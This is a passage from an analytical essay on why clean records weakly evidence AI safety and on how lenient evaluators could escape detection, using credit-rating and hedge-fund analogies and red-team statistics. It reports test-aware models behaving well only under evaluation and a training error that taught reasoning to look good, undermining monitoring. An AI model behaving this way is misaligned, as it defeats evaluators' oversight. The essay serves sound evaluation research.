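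If S takes the value y, each borrower's chance of default is Φ((Φ⁻¹(p) − √ρ · y) / √(1 − ρ)), where Φ(x) is the share of the bell curve below x. Once y is fixed, the defaults are independent, so the chance of none among 800 borrowers is (1 − each borrower's chance of default)⁸⁰⁰. Pluto and Tasche average this over all possible values of y and find the p that makes the average 5%.

With an asset correlation of 12%, the lowest value in the Basel II formula for companies, the bound rises from 0.37% to 1.31%. The 800 borrowers then provide only as much assurance as about 227 independent ones. The effect is large even though the defaults are only weakly correlated. Two borrowers default together only if the assets of both fall below a low threshold, so at this default rate an asset correlation of 12% means a correlation of only about 1.4% between defaults. The effect also grows with the confidence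 the bank requires. At 99.9% confidence, the bound rises from 0.86% to 5.29%.

A longer record helps a good deal. If the same borrowers go five years without a default, the bound on the yearly rate falls to 0.16%, even though Pluto and Tasche assume that one year's economy partly resembles the next. Five years are likely to include some bad ones, and avoiding default in bad years is stronger evidence that borrowers are safe. The record behind the mortgage ratings contained few bad years.

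### Shared causes among AI systems

Many AI systems share a developer, training methods and much of their training data. Suppose 30 systems come from five developers, and each developer's systems either all fail or all survive. The record then contains only five independent cases, and if none has failed, the 95% upper confidence bound on the failure rate is 45%.

Failures of real systems are unlikely to be so strongly correlated. The next table uses the beta-binomial model, a standard way to describe partial dependence. In this model, the systems share a failure rate drawn at random and fail independently given that rate.

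| Correlation between two systems' failures | Upper bound for 30 systems with no failure |
|---|---|
| 0 | 9.5% |
| 0.1 | 21% |
| 0.4 | 52% |
| 1 | 95% |

Nobody knows which row applies to catastrophes, but researchers have measured the correlation for ordinary mistakes. In *Preference Optimization Drives Monoculture in LLM Prediction Markets*, Begin, Gho and colleagues (2026) had ten copies of one model bet on which of two answers to a question was true. The copies' errors had a correlation ρ of 0.70. The researchers converted this to an equivalent number of independent forecasters using the formula N / (1 + (N − 1)ρ), which gives about 1.4 for ten copies. Using forty copies barely raised this number, because it can never exceed 1/ρ.

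Models from four different families had a lower correlation, 0.40, but ten of them would still count as only 2.2 independent forecasters. Part of the similarity came from preference optimization, a stage of training that steers a model towards answers that people or other models rate more highly. In one model it raised the correlation between copies from 0.56 to 0.80. These were fairly small models, and the questions came from a test built around popular misconceptions, which may have caused them to make the same errors.

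Larger models from rival companies also make similar mistakes. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) compared forecasts by GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 questions whose answers were already known, and found correlations of 0.74 to 0.82 between their errors. But some answers had probably leaked into the training data, so the models may have shared knowledge as well as errors.

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) reports that when two models on one leaderboard both got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong answer about 60% of the time, compared with 33% if they had picked among the wrong answers at random. More accurate models had more strongly correlated errors, even when they came from different companies.

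Choosing dissimilar models removes part of the problem of shared errors. Tieman and Markou (2026), in *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models*, measured the similarity of 38 models' writing by how well a file-compression program could shrink two models' texts together. They then compared the models' errors on ten other tests. The most similar pairs scored 0.167 for giving the same wrong answers, on a scale where zero is the agreement expected by chance. The least similar pairs scored 0.086, which is about half as much but still above chance.

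A wrong answer on a quiz is far from a catastrophe, which also requires an opportunity, such as a user with a harmful plan or an unguarded network. These opportunities may be largely independent of one another, but serious faults can also share a cause. Redwood Research's *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes* describes a technical error that let about 8% of Claude Mythos's written reasoning affect its rewards in training. This can teach a model to write reasoning that looks good, which makes the reasoning less useful for detecting bad intentions. The error went unnoticed for a long time and also affected Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6, so assessments that relied on the three models' reasoning would all have had the same weakness.

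Heavy use of a single model does not solve this problem. A million harmless conversations are good evidence that the next ordinary conversation will be harmless. But if the model has a flaw that appears only in a situation that has not yet come up, the flaw could not have affected any of them, so a million conversations are no better evidence about it than one.

### Telling a strict evaluator from a lenient one

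Suppose a strict evaluator passes systems that have a 0.1% chance of causing a catastrophe in a year, and a lenient one passes systems that have a 1% chance. All the rates in this comparison are illustrative, since nobody knows the real ones. A reader does not know which kind a particular organisation is, and starts out thinking both equally likely.

A system-year is one system used for one year. The probability that a system-year passes without a catastrophe is 0.999 if the evaluator is strict and 0.99 if it is lenient, so each clean system-year favours "strict" by a likelihood ratio of 0.999/0.99, or about 1.009. If the system-years are independent, their ratios multiply, so favouring "strict" by 20 to 1 takes ln 20 / ln(0.999/0.99), or about 331, clean system-years. If ten of the evaluator's systems are in use at any time, that takes about 33 years.

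A catastrophe is ten times as probable under the lenient hypothesis (1% against 0.1%), so one of them cancels out about 254 clean system-years.

| Record, with ten systems in use | Likelihood ratio |
|---|---|
| 1 year, no catastrophe | 1.1 to 1 for strict |
| 10 years, no catastrophe | 2.5 to 1 for strict |
| 33 years, no catastrophe | 20 to 1 for strict |
| 10 years, one catastrophe | 4.1 to 1 for lenient |
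| 10 years, two unrelated catastrophes | 41 to 1 for lenient |
| 33 years, one catastrophe | 2 to 1 for strict |

A strict evaluator has about a 10% chance of seeing at least one catastrophe in the first decade, and a lenient evaluator has a 63% chance. A single catastrophe in that time would therefore make most readers suspicious, but it would not prove that the evaluator was lenient. A lenient evaluator of this kind would probably attract suspicion within ten years, but only because a system it had passed caused a catastrophe. Two catastrophes would be strong evidence of leniency if they were unrelated, but only slightly stronger evidence than one if both came from the same fault in training.

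Lower rates make the wait much longer. If the strict evaluator passes systems with a 0.01% yearly chance of catastrophe and the lenient one passes systems with a 0.1% chance, reaching 20 to 1 takes about 3,300 clean system-years, or more than three centuries at ten a year. Mild leniency is about as hard to detect, since telling an evaluator that passes systems at 0.1% from one that passes them at 0.2% takes about 3,000 clean system-years.

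Even these figures overstate what a clean record can show, because they are calculated as if systems from the first and thirty-third years were comparable. AI systems change so quickly that a clean record for old ones is weak evidence about their successors. If only systems from the past two years are similar enough to count, an evaluator with ten systems in use never has more than 20 relevant system-years, and its clean record can never favour "strict" by more than 1.2 to 1. Any correlation between the systems would weaken the evidence further.

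### The same limit applies to tests

An evaluator can put thousands of test questions to a model in a day instead of waiting for years to pass. Each test, like each year, may or may not produce a failure, so similar arithmetic applies. Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, works out that arithmetic for red-team evaluations, in which testers try to get a model to do something harmful.

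One widely used set, AdvBench, has 520 prompts that ask for harmful material. Kaur compares two possible rates at which a model answers such prompts harmfully, 0.1% and 0.05%. If the model gives no harmful answers to the 520 prompts, the likelihood ratio of the worse rate to the better one is (0.999/0.9995)^520, or 0.77. A reader who thought the two rates equally likely would lower the probability of the worse one from 50% to about 44%. The 95% upper bound on the rate of harmful answers is 0.57%, or about one in 174.

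The same test is much more informative about common failures. If the two possible rates are 1% and 0.5%, a clean result lowers the probability of the worse one from 50% to about 7%. At these rates, even a single harmful answer would favour the better rate, because the worse one would have produced five on average. At the original, lower rates, one harmful answer favours the worse rate by 1.54 to 1. This is slightly stronger evidence than a clean result provides for the better rate, and the difference in strength grows as the harm becomes rarer.

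Kaur defines an evaluation's evidential ceiling as the largest factor by which one result can shift the odds, given a fixed testing budget. Suppose testers can run 100,000 independent prompts and want a clean result to at least halve the odds that the harm rate is p rather than half of p. Then p must be at least ln 2 / (100,000 × 0.5), or about 1.4 in 100,000. If the harm is rarer than that, even a clean result on all 100,000 prompts can't halve the odds. Kaur does not claim that any particular danger, such as help with biological weapons, is that rare, because nobody has good measurements of how often models provide such help.

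Halving the odds is also a modest aim. In Kaur's framework, the evidence required depends on how bad each of the two possible mistakes would be. A regulator that starts from even odds and thinks releasing an unsafe model is 100 times as bad as delaying a safe one needs a test with no failures to shift the odds by a factor of 100. That takes 915 prompts if the worse rate is 1%, but 92,097 if it is 0.01%. The largest of the eight public test sets that Kaur examined had 2,100 prompts.

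Making a test more discriminating is often more worthwhile than making it larger. Suppose, using percentages Kaur chose for illustration, that a team of skilled attackers gets harmful output from 90% of unsafe models and 10% of acceptable ones. If one such campaign fails, the odds that the model is unsafe fall by a factor of (1 − 0.1)/(1 − 0.9), which is nine. A fixed set of prompts with a harm rate of 0.1% would need roughly 4,400 prompts to lower the odds as much. If a second team succeeds against 90% of unsafe models but also 85% of acceptable ones, a failed campaign lowers the odds by a factor of only 1.5, and five failures are weaker evidence than one failure by the first team. A high success rate for attackers is therefore not enough to make a test useful.

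To learn its own success rates, a team has to test its methods on models whose abilities it already knows, including one that has the dangerous ability. Kaur notes that laboratories often build such models but almost never report how often their testers succeed against them.

Testers may also be able to estimate the chance of a rare event by dividing it into more common steps. *Clean Sheets and Checkpoints* (2026) studies statistical bounds on the chance that an AI agent completes a many-step task within a set number of attempts. If a cyberattack has four steps, and the agent has a 10% chance of completing each one after finishing the last, its chance of completing the whole attack is 1 in 10,000. Testers who start the agent at each step in turn have to estimate four chances of 10%, which takes far fewer trials. However, they have to guess the right steps, and an agent could complete the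 attack in a different way.

All of these sample sizes assume that the trials are independent, but test prompts often aren't, because their writers tend to produce many variations on a few templates. If the prompts come in groups of 25, with a correlation of 0.1 within each group, 520 prompts provide about as much information as 153 independent ones. The messages in an adaptive campaign are also dependent, so an expert who sends 100 messages, each based on the reply to the last, has run one trial.

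The most worrying shared cause is the model itself. If it can detect when it is being tested, and behaves well whenever it does detect a test, then every test result depends on the same decision. An evaluator learns almost nothing new from adding more tests that the model recognises.

A clean result also applies only to the kind of situation the testers tried. Kaur compared two public sets of harmful prompts with 9,089 real questions from users, and found the test prompts more than three times as similar to one another as to the real questions. Those questions came from ordinary use, so the test prompts may resemble real attacks more closely than they resemble the questions. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Young (2026), in *Questionnaire Responses Do Not Capture the Safety of AI Agents*, raise a related concern about tests that describe a situation and ask a model what it would do. An agent at work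 receives a stream of emails, files and messages, and can act on them with tools. They argue that its behaviour at work may differ greatly from its answer to a short question, although they acknowledge that their evidence is preliminary.

### When a catastrophe would remove the record-keepers

A clean record might be even weaker evidence of safety if the catastrophe would leave nobody to record it. People who study their own history can never find that humanity died out, however likely that once was. *Anthropic Shadow* (Ćirković, Sandberg and Bostrom, 2010) argues that this makes historical records misleading about extreme risks. It mainly discusses natural disasters such as asteroid impacts and giant volcanic eruptions.

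In their simplest model, a disaster happens in a given period with probability P, and humanity survives it with probability Q. There are two ways for humanity to exist at the end: no disaster happens (probability 1 − P), or one happens and humanity survives (PQ). Among the histories that still contain people, the share with a disaster is therefore

PQ / (1 − P + PQ)

With P at 50% and Q at 10%, survivors would infer a probability of 1/11, or about 9%, from their past. Ćirković and colleagues conclude that the true probability is 5.5 times as high. As Q approaches zero, this factor grows without limit, and they say we should then have no confidence in estimates based on history.

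*SSA rejects anthropic shadow, too*, an essay critical of this argument, describes a popular version of it. In that version, surviving the Cold War is no evidence about the risk of nuclear war, because people would find themselves in a surviving world even if 99% of possible worlds had been destroyed. Applied to AI, the argument would imply that decades without an AI-caused extinction are no evidence that evaluators were right to call the risk low.

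Thomas (2024), in *Dispelling the Anthropic Shadow*, replies that what we should believe depends on the evidence we have, not on whether we could have had different evidence. Thomas agrees that if we take survival for granted, past disasters will look rarer than they are. But survival is also evidence that disasters are rare, because it is more probable if they are. Thomas shows that the two effects cancel out, so the observed frequency is a sound guide.

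Suppose that people look back over 11 periods and find one disaster, which humanity survived. The probability of this history is 11 × P × (1 − P)^10 × Q, which is about 72 times as high when P is 1/11 as when P is 1/2, whatever the value of Q. So these people should not multiply the observed frequency of 1/11 by the disputed factor of 5.5, which would give 1/2. If P were 1/2, survivors would expect to see about one disaster in 11 periods, but there would very probably be no survivors. Thomas compares the mistake to base-rate neglect, in which someone trusts a medical test without considering how common the disease is.

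To test the intuition behind the shadow, Thomas imagines Jill, a Martian who studies the Earth and whose existence doesn't depend on what happens there. She could have discovered that a volcano had wiped out humanity, but she finds that none has, and she can clearly treat this as evidence that such eruptions are rare. Jack, who lives on Earth, knows the same facts about its history. The only difference is that he knows he is Jack and she knows she is Jill, and Thomas sees no reason why that should bear on how volcanoes behave.

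This reply assumes that people should match their beliefs to known chances even when an event affects how many people will exist. Thomas accepts that this assumption is likely to be controversial. Some theories about how to reason from one's own existence contradict it, at least for someone who does not yet know who they are. But *SSA rejects anthropic shadow, too* argues that the shadow also fails under the self-sampling assumption, a rival approach in which you reason as if you were randomly chosen from all the observers who exist.

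Suppose a large universe contains 100 worlds with a low risk of nuclear war, of which 90 survive, and 100 with a high risk, of which 10 survive. Most survivors live in low-risk worlds, so a survivor has good reason to think that the risk in their own world was low.

Before this debate, Tegmark and Bostrom had tried to avoid the problem. In *How unlikely is a doomsday catastrophe?* (2005), they used the date of the Earth's formation, instead of its survival, to estimate the frequency of cosmic disasters that would destroy it. If such disasters were frequent, most observers would live on planets that had formed early, since later ones would rarely last long enough to produce any. The Earth formed rather late, which suggests that the disasters happen, on average, no more than once in 2.5 billion years. Thomas applies the ordinary no-failure calculation to the 13.7 billion years since the Big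 Bang and gets a limit of once in 4.5 billion years, so using the formation date nearly halved the minimum average interval.

Thomas's objection seems right, but it only makes survival ordinary evidence, subject to the same bound as any other clean record. If the years are independent, 45 years of Cold War without a nuclear war show only that the yearly chance was below about 6.4%. The anthropic shadow also matters less for AI than it may seem, because most events that would count as AI catastrophes, for instance under the FRONTIER Act's definition, would leave plenty of people to record them.

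A more ordinary selection problem could affect the record of AI evaluators. Thomas describes a researcher who finds ten centenarians on a Mediterranean diet and notes that none has had a fatal heart attack. This is no evidence for the diet, because the researcher chose people who were still alive. If the researcher had picked them at random in their youth and all ten had reached 100, their survival would have been good evidence. Similarly, a list of evaluators now in business would omit any that had closed after missing a disaster, so those on the list would look better than evaluators as a whole. S&P avoids this mistake by using static pools, which keep the companies that default.

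## Could a lenient AI evaluator go undetected longer than a lenient rater?

Rating agencies have long argued that leniency would lose them business, because investors would stop believing their ratings and issuers would stop paying for them. AI evaluators can make the same argument, but its strength depends on how likely leniency is to be exposed.

### The price of exposure

Suppose an evaluator makes a profit of $10 million a year and could make an extra amount g by being lenient, perhaps because developers would give it more work. Let q be the chance that a year of leniency leads to exposure, and L the present value of the profits the evaluator would then lose. Being careful pays better as long as

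g < q × L

If exposure would end the business, and the evaluator discounts each further year of profit by 10%, L is $9 million + $8.1 million + $7.3 million and so on, a total of $90 million. To be worthwhile, leniency has to bring in more than $18 million a year when q is 20%, $1.8 million when q is 2%, and $180,000 when q is 0.2%. These thresholds are the same whether the evaluator plans to be lenient for one year or until somebody notices.

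Strictly speaking, q is the amount that leniency adds to the chance of exposure, because a careful evaluator can also be blamed for bad luck. Suppose an evaluator has ten systems in use, and each has a 1% yearly chance of causing a catastrophe if the evaluator is lenient and 0.1% if it is strict. Leniency then adds about 8.6 percentage points to the yearly chance of exposure. If both rates were ten times lower, it would add only 0.9 points.

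*The Credit Ratings Game* (Bolton, Freixas and Shapiro, 2010) analyses this trade-off for rating agencies. In its model, an investment is equally likely to be good or bad. A good one never defaults, and a bad one defaults with probability p. The rater privately receives a signal that is right with probability e, and it earns its fee only if the issuer likes the proposed rating enough to publish it. If the signal is bad, the investment will default with probability e × p, so the rater inflates the rating whenever its fee is larger than e × p × the value of its reputation.

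For example, suppose a rater's signal is right 90% of the time and its reputation is worth ten fees. If bad investments default 20% of the time, inflating a rating earns the rater one fee but costs it 1.8 on average, so it tells the truth. If they default only 5% of the time, the average cost falls to 0.45 fees and the rater inflates, even though it values its reputation just as much.

Bolton and colleagues also assume that lies are easy to detect. In their model, investors learn for certain whether the rater lied when a default occurs, and learn nothing otherwise. If the rater lied, they ignore its ratings from then on. Bolton and colleagues call this assumption somewhat extreme, since in practice it is hard to establish even afterwards that a rater misled anyone. After an AI catastrophe, investigators would have to show that the AI system caused it and that the evaluator should have known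 better. If they managed this only half the time, q would halve.

A rater can also be lenient because it spends too little on its methods. Bar-Isaac and Shapiro (2010), in *Ratings Quality over the Business Cycle*, study a rater that chooses what wage w to pay its analysts. Better-paid analysts have a higher chance z of recognising a bad investment. If λ is the share of good investments, the chance that the rater mistakes a bad investment for a good one in any period is m = (1 − λ)(1 − z). With π as the fee for a good rating and δ as the weight the rater gives to the next period, the value of its reputation is

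V = π(λ + m) − w + δ(1 − mp)V

The first term is the expected fee, which the rater earns for both correct and mistaken good ratings. The last term is the value of staying in business. Here investors permanently abandon the rater after any default on an investment it rated highly, whether it lied or made a mistake.

Bar-Isaac and Shapiro prove that spending on accuracy falls as p falls. A lower p also makes a reputation worth more, because it is less likely to end, but this opposing effect is always weaker. If p were zero, the rater would do best to spend nothing on accuracy. Investors who understood this would ignore its ratings, and issuers would stop buying them. AI evaluators might not lose business this way, because a law such as the proposed FRONTIER Act would require the largest developers to retain a verifier even if nobody believed its reports.

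An assessor's sources of income matter too. In *Rating the raters*, Mathis, McAndrews and Rochet (2009) found that concern for its reputation keeps a rater honest only if enough of its income comes from something other than rating complex products. When complex products become a major source of income, the rater is sometimes too lax, and once its reputation is good enough, it always inflates its ratings. Bolton and colleagues describe the model as one in which a rater may build its reputation with accurate ratings and later exploit it. Mathis and colleagues point out that the share of subprime mortgage securities rated AAA rose over the eight years before they wrote, which fits their prediction, although other things could have caused the rise.

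A rater can build a reputation by being honest only if investors see how the products it rated turned out. An AI evaluator might not need to start out honest, since even a lenient one would probably have a clean record from the start. A firm that earns most of its money from other work, such as ordinary security audits, has more to lose from a scandal than a specialist in frontier AI does.

An assessor may also survive being exposed as lenient. None of the large rating agencies collapsed as the auditing firm Arthur Andersen did after the Enron scandal. Baghai and Becker's *Reputations and Credit Ratings* examines what happened after a procedural mistake shut S&P out of much of the market for rating commercial mortgage securities. S&P then eased its standards relative to other raters and regained part of the lost business. The mistake was not a case of leniency, but the recovery suggests that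 an assessor may find leniency more attractive after its reputation is damaged.

### Oz and his five good years

The reputation models don't establish how good a record an assessor with no skill can produce. *The Hedge Fund Game* (Foster and Young, 2007) answers this for fund managers. In its example, a man named Oz starts a hedge fund with $100 million from investors and charges a yearly fee of 2% of the fund plus 20% of any return above that of government bonds.

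Oz has no talent for investing. At the start of the year he sells about 111 options, each of which pays its buyer $1 million if a certain event with a 10% chance occurs, such as an unusually large rise in the stock market. Each option sells for its expected cost of $100,000, so he collects about $11 million, which brings the fund to $111 million. He puts it all into Treasury bills that yield 4%. In nine years out of ten, the options expire worthless and the fund grows to $115.5 million. If the event occurs, Oz pays the option holders $111 million and his investors are left with $4.5 million.

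Oz has a 59% chance (0.9⁵) of getting through five years without a crash. If he then closes the fund, nobody will discover what he was doing. His expected fees over the five years are more than $19 million, even though his investors' average return before fees is about what the Treasury bills alone would have paid.

Foster and Young turn this into a theorem. Let x₁ be the factor by which a fund outgrows its benchmark in the first year, x₂ the factor in the second, and so on for T years. For any such series in which the fund at least keeps up with the benchmark every year, a manager with no skill can produce the same series with probability

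1 / (x₁ × x₂ × … × x_T)

Each year the manager sells options that pay out with probability 1 − 1/x. The fund then outgrows its benchmark by a factor of x with probability 1/x, and otherwise loses everything. On average it gains nothing over the benchmark, since x × 1/x = 1. A manager who fakes the same excess return α every year avoids exposure for T years with probability (1 + α)^(−T).

| Faked excess return per year | Unexposed after 5 years | After 10 years | After 20 years |
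|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 95% | 91% | 82% |
| 3% | 86% | 74% | 55% |
| 5% | 78% | 61% | 38% |
| 10% | 62% | 39% | 15% |
| 20% | 40% | 16% | 3% |

A manager who fakes a 3% excess return for ten years also collects, on average, at least 74% of the fees that a manager with real skill would earn from the same record.

Changing how managers are paid does little to separate skilled managers from unskilled ones. Suppose Oz is paid only once, after ten years, and receives 20% of the fund's total gain above the benchmark, which doubles in that time. By faking an extra 3% a year, he still has a 74% chance of collecting $13.8 million on a $100 million fund. If he has to keep some of his own money in the fund, he can offset the risk with trades elsewhere. Requiring a deposit that managers forfeit after a crash also burdens skilled managers, who could have earned excess returns by investing that money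 themselves. Foster and Young show that any penalty large enough to keep out unskilled managers who don't mind risk also keeps out skilled ones.

Foster and Young (2010), in *Gaming Performance Fees By Portfolio Managers*, conclude that postponed bonuses and repayment clauses will not stop the gaming unless investors can also see managers' positions and strategies. Anyone who saw Oz's options would understand his profits in his first good year, without waiting for a crash. However, in their earlier paper they warn that it is extremely hard to design a risk measure that managers cannot get around with more complicated trades.

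Like Oz, a lenient AI evaluator has many good years and, rarely, a terrible one. As with Oz, its intentions matter little. Foster and Young note that a manager who wrongly believes in his own skill harms investors as much as a con artist does. They also warn that if investors can't tell good managers from bad ones, they may lose confidence in all of them. Likewise, if customers can't tell strict evaluators from lenient ones, they may not pay extra for strictness.

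But in some ways the evaluator has an easier task than Oz. Oz has to take more risk to fake a better record, so a manager who fakes 20% a year has only a 16% chance of lasting ten years, compared with 91% for one who fakes 1%. An evaluator's chance of being caught depends on the systems it passes, not on the risk figure it publishes, so claiming a risk of one in a million is no more dangerous to it than claiming one in a thousand. Also, a fund's crash shows up in its accounts, whereas people may argue for years about what caused an AI catastrophe.

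In other ways the evaluator is worse off. Oz knows the odds of his event and can choose them, while an evaluator that has passed a dangerous system may not know how dangerous it is. Penalties could also work better against evaluators than against fund managers, because strict evaluators have no special talent for investing the money they would have to deposit. Suppose an evaluator forfeits a $100 million deposit if any of its ten systems causes a catastrophe. At the rates used above, the expected yearly loss is about $9.6 million for a lenient evaluator and $1 million for a strict one, so an extra fee of $5 million a year would attract only the strict one. If the rates were ten times lower, the deposit would have to be about $1 billion to have the same effect. The deposit would not deter evaluators that are lenient by mistake, since they expect to keep their money.

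Seeing an evaluator's tests, raw results and reasoning is the counterpart of seeing Oz's options. An evaluator can't publish all of this material, because some of it would reveal developers' secrets or help someone misuse a system, but another expert with secure access could check it.

### Passing a test without knowing anything

The difficulties so far come from having too few catastrophes to count. But an ignorant evaluator may be able to pass even when there are plenty of outcomes to check, such as when it publishes probabilities for a long series of more ordinary events.

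The usual test of a forecaster is calibration. In 1998, Foster and Vohra showed that someone who knows nothing about the weather can pass this test, whatever the weather does, by using a partly random method to choose forecasts of rain. Later work extended the result to many other tests. Olszewski surveys this research in *Calibration and Expert Testing* (2015) and calls its early results surprising.

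*Testable Forecasts* (Pomatto, 2019) gives a simple example of the trick. Over ten days there are 1,024 possible sequences of rain and no rain. A tester chooses a benchmark forecast that gives every sequence some chance, and passes any forecaster who gave the sequence that occurs a higher probability than the benchmark did. An ignorant forecaster picks one sequence at random, declares it impossible, and spreads the probability the benchmark gave it over all the others. Every other sequence then has a higher probability than under the benchmark, so he fails only if the one he picked occurs, which has a 1 in 1,024 chance.

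The general result has three main conditions:

- The test reaches a verdict after a finite amount of data.
- It is very unlikely to fail a true expert, whatever the real probabilities are.
- The forecaster knows how the test works.

Under these conditions, an ignorant forecaster can pass with almost the same probability that the test guarantees to a true expert. Olszewski and Sandroni (2008) prove this in *Strategic Manipulation of Empirical Tests* by treating the test as a game between the forecaster and nature. Whatever process nature uses to produce the data, a forecast of that process would pass. The minimax theorem, a standard result about games in which one side's gain is the other's loss, then guarantees that a single random mixture of forecasts does nearly as well against every process. Even if a test would eventually catch an ignorant forecaster, he can avoid rejection for any number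 of periods he chooses in advance.

The theorem doesn't apply if the tester can rule out enough possibilities. In the simplest case, the tester knows that one of two processes is producing the data and has enough data to tell them apart. An ignorant forecaster has to guess which one it is, with about a 50% chance of being wrong. Olszewski and Sandroni also give a less restrictive example, in which the tester excludes only processes that are too much like tossing a coin. A forecaster passes if the observed outcomes were, say, 20 times as probable under his forecasts as under coin tosses. With enough data, a true expert will probably pass, but no strategy guarantees that an ignorant forecaster will.

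Pomatto shows that restricting the permitted processes is enough for a good test to exist if some average of them is very different from each individual process. An outsider who was unsure which process was real would forecast using such an average. The tester passes the forecaster only if he gave the actual outcomes a higher probability than this outsider would have. Pomatto also proves that, for a given amount of data and a given risk of failing a true expert, some test of this likelihood-ratio type is at least as hard to manipulate as any other test.

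Some restrictions that sound strong do not help the tester. A process is exchangeable if the order of its outcomes carries no information, as with repeated tosses of the same bent coin. *A prequential test for exchangeable theories* (2013) shows that an ignorant forecaster can still pass if the tester has finite data and knows only that the process is exchangeable. With infinite data, a test exists that he cannot manipulate. *A nonmanipulable test* (2009) constructs one without restricting the processes, but the test requires the forecaster to state a complete theory of the future at the start. Shmaya (2008) proved in *Many inspections are manipulable* that, without restrictions on the process, a forecaster who forecasts only one period at a time can manipulate all but some very exotic tests, even with infinite data.

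A tester may do better by keeping the test secret. In a two-period example by Olszewski and Sandroni, a forecaster who correctly anticipates the tester's choice can pass with a probability close to 37.5%, but a tester who correctly anticipates the forecaster's strategy can limit that probability to 25%. Choosing a test at random isn't enough if the forecaster knows the odds of each test, because he can then plan for those odds.

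Comparing rival forecasters can also help. *A Cardinal Comparison of Experts* (2019) describes earlier research on a tester who compares two forecasters, one of whom knows the true process. Either the test identifies the informed one, or the ignorant one's forecasts are close enough to the informed one's to do little harm. The comparison doesn't provide this assurance if both are ignorant. *Testing Experts Who Can Learn* (2023) replaces the test with a contract whose payments depend on outcomes. If experts can gather more information after they sign, some contracts can attract them and still deter charlatans.

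An AI evaluator scored only on catastrophes needs none of these tricks, since it can write "very low" every year and will probably look right. The theorem matters for the richer records that might replace a count of catastrophes. It implies that many correct-looking forecasts are not enough to prove expertise, and that a good scoring scheme should compare evaluators with one another or with a well-chosen benchmark.

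### Ten clean years

Suppose the systems an evaluator has approved have a combined 2% chance each year of causing a visible catastrophe. If the years are independent, the chance of ten years without one is 0.98¹⁰, or about 82%. Over 20 years the chance is about 67%, and a catastrophe becomes more likely than not after 35 years.

How long a lenient rater lasts depends on what counts as being caught. Moody's had sharply downgraded most of the worst mortgage securities within three years of their issue. But the agency that Griffin and Tang studied had broken its own standard for AAA ratings for ten years before the mass downgrades. An evaluator whose only threat of exposure was a 2% yearly risk would have an 82% chance of going undetected for ten years.

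Credit raters have many more cases than AI evaluators. A rater that gives 1,000 independent borrowers a 1% chance of default in a year, when the true chance is 2%, can expect about 20 defaults instead of 10. It has a 78% chance of seeing at least 17, which would happen only about 3% of the time if its figure were right. Real borrowers are not independent, so this overstates the evidence from one year, but an evaluator with ten systems still has far less evidence.

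AI systems also go out of use quickly. If a system has a 1% yearly chance of causing a catastrophe and its developer withdraws it after 18 months, it has a 98.5% chance of never causing one. A mortgage security can last for decades, which leaves more time for a bad rating to show. When an AI system does fail, the evaluator may already have changed its methods, and it can argue that the failure reflects methods it no longer uses.

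The threat of damages adds little incentive to be strict if the evaluator couldn't pay them. An evaluator with $50 million in assets and a 2% yearly chance of catastrophe can expect to lose at most $1 million a year to lawsuits, whether the catastrophe would do $1 billion or $1 trillion of damage. In the most extreme catastrophe, no one would be left to file a lawsuit. A catastrophe might also lead governments to shut down the whole industry. Strict evaluators would then lose their future fees too, so their strictness would do little to protect them.

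These arguments for long persistence assume that the risk stays the same, but AI capabilities are growing rapidly. If the combined yearly chance of catastrophe started at 2% and doubled every two years, the chance of ten years without a catastrophe would be about 24%, compared with 82% if the risk stayed at 2%. Better safeguards could slow or reverse the growth in risk. But an evaluator that keeps using methods designed for weaker systems would become more lenient as AI systems improve, and might be exposed sooner.

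People inside the evaluator or the developer may also speak out. They have seen the tests and heard the arguments over how to word the conclusions, so they can recognise leniency before a catastrophe. At the rating agencies, however, the public learned of internal emails about such problems only from official investigations after the crash. In October 2006, an S&P employee complained in an email about severe understaffing, and in April 2007 an analyst at one of the main agencies wrote that an investment "could be structured by cows and we would rate it". Legal protection for whistleblowers and a safe place to report concerns would make earlier disclosure more likely, but staff who share their employer's mistaken assumptions wouldn't see a problem to report.

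Rival evaluators could repeat the tests. If an AI system is open to the public, a rival needs only ordinary access to try some of the same attacks, and one success can refute a claim that the safeguards hold. An outsider who doubted a mortgage security, by contrast, needed data on thousands of loans. But rivals can't test systems that a developer uses only internally, and competition can also do harm. In the model by Bolton and colleagues, two raters often serve investors less well than one, because the issuer can get both opinions and publish only the more favorable one. Retesting therefore helps most when somebody other than the developer chooses the second evaluator and all the results become public.

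Licensing could limit competition among AI verifiers. In 1975 the SEC created a category of officially recognised rating agencies, and other regulators came to rely on it. Mergers reduced the seven original members to three, and the SEC admitted no newcomer until 2003. A small group of licensed AI verifiers could be similarly protected from competition, and their fees would then depend less on whether readers trusted them.

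AI evaluators also face more suspicion at the start than raters did. By the time of the mortgage boom, the rating agencies had decades of respectable results on corporate bonds, and many investors took their ratings at face value. Bolton and colleagues find that inflating ratings is more profitable when more investors are this trusting. AI evaluators have no comparable record, and critics already object to their methods and to developers choosing their own evaluators. This suspicion reduces the gain from leniency, but it does not help readers tell which evaluators are lenient, and readers who discount every assessment equally do not reward strictness. Raters had critics too, and the boom continued for about two years after Wachovia's analysts attacked S&P's assumptions.

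The next table combines all these other routes to exposure into one yearly probability. It keeps the 2% chance of a catastrophe, assumes that a catastrophe always exposes the evaluator, and treats the other routes as independent of a catastrophe. The last column applies the inequality from the start of this section, with $90 million at stake.

| Yearly chance of exposure by other means | Chance of ten years without exposure | Extra yearly profit above which leniency pays |
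|---|---|---|
| 0% | 82% | $1.8 million |
| 5% | 49% | $6.2 million |
| 10% | 28% | $10.6 million |
| 20% | 9% | $19.4 million |

Nobody has measured the figures in the first column, and they probably differ a great deal between evaluators. If an evaluator's total yearly chance of exposure is above about 6.7%, it is more likely than not to be caught within ten years. An evaluator whose tests outsiders can repeat, and whose staff can safely speak, might well be above that threshold even if no catastrophe ever happens. One that assesses internal systems under a confidential contract, and publishes little more than its conclusion, could easily stay below it and go undetected longer than the lenient raters.

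## Which AI assessments have already been corrected by later events?

Some published AI safety assessments have already turned out to be partly wrong, and no catastrophe was needed to show it. Most of the documented corrections come from Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, which publishes a risk report every few months and has changed a rating in an old one.

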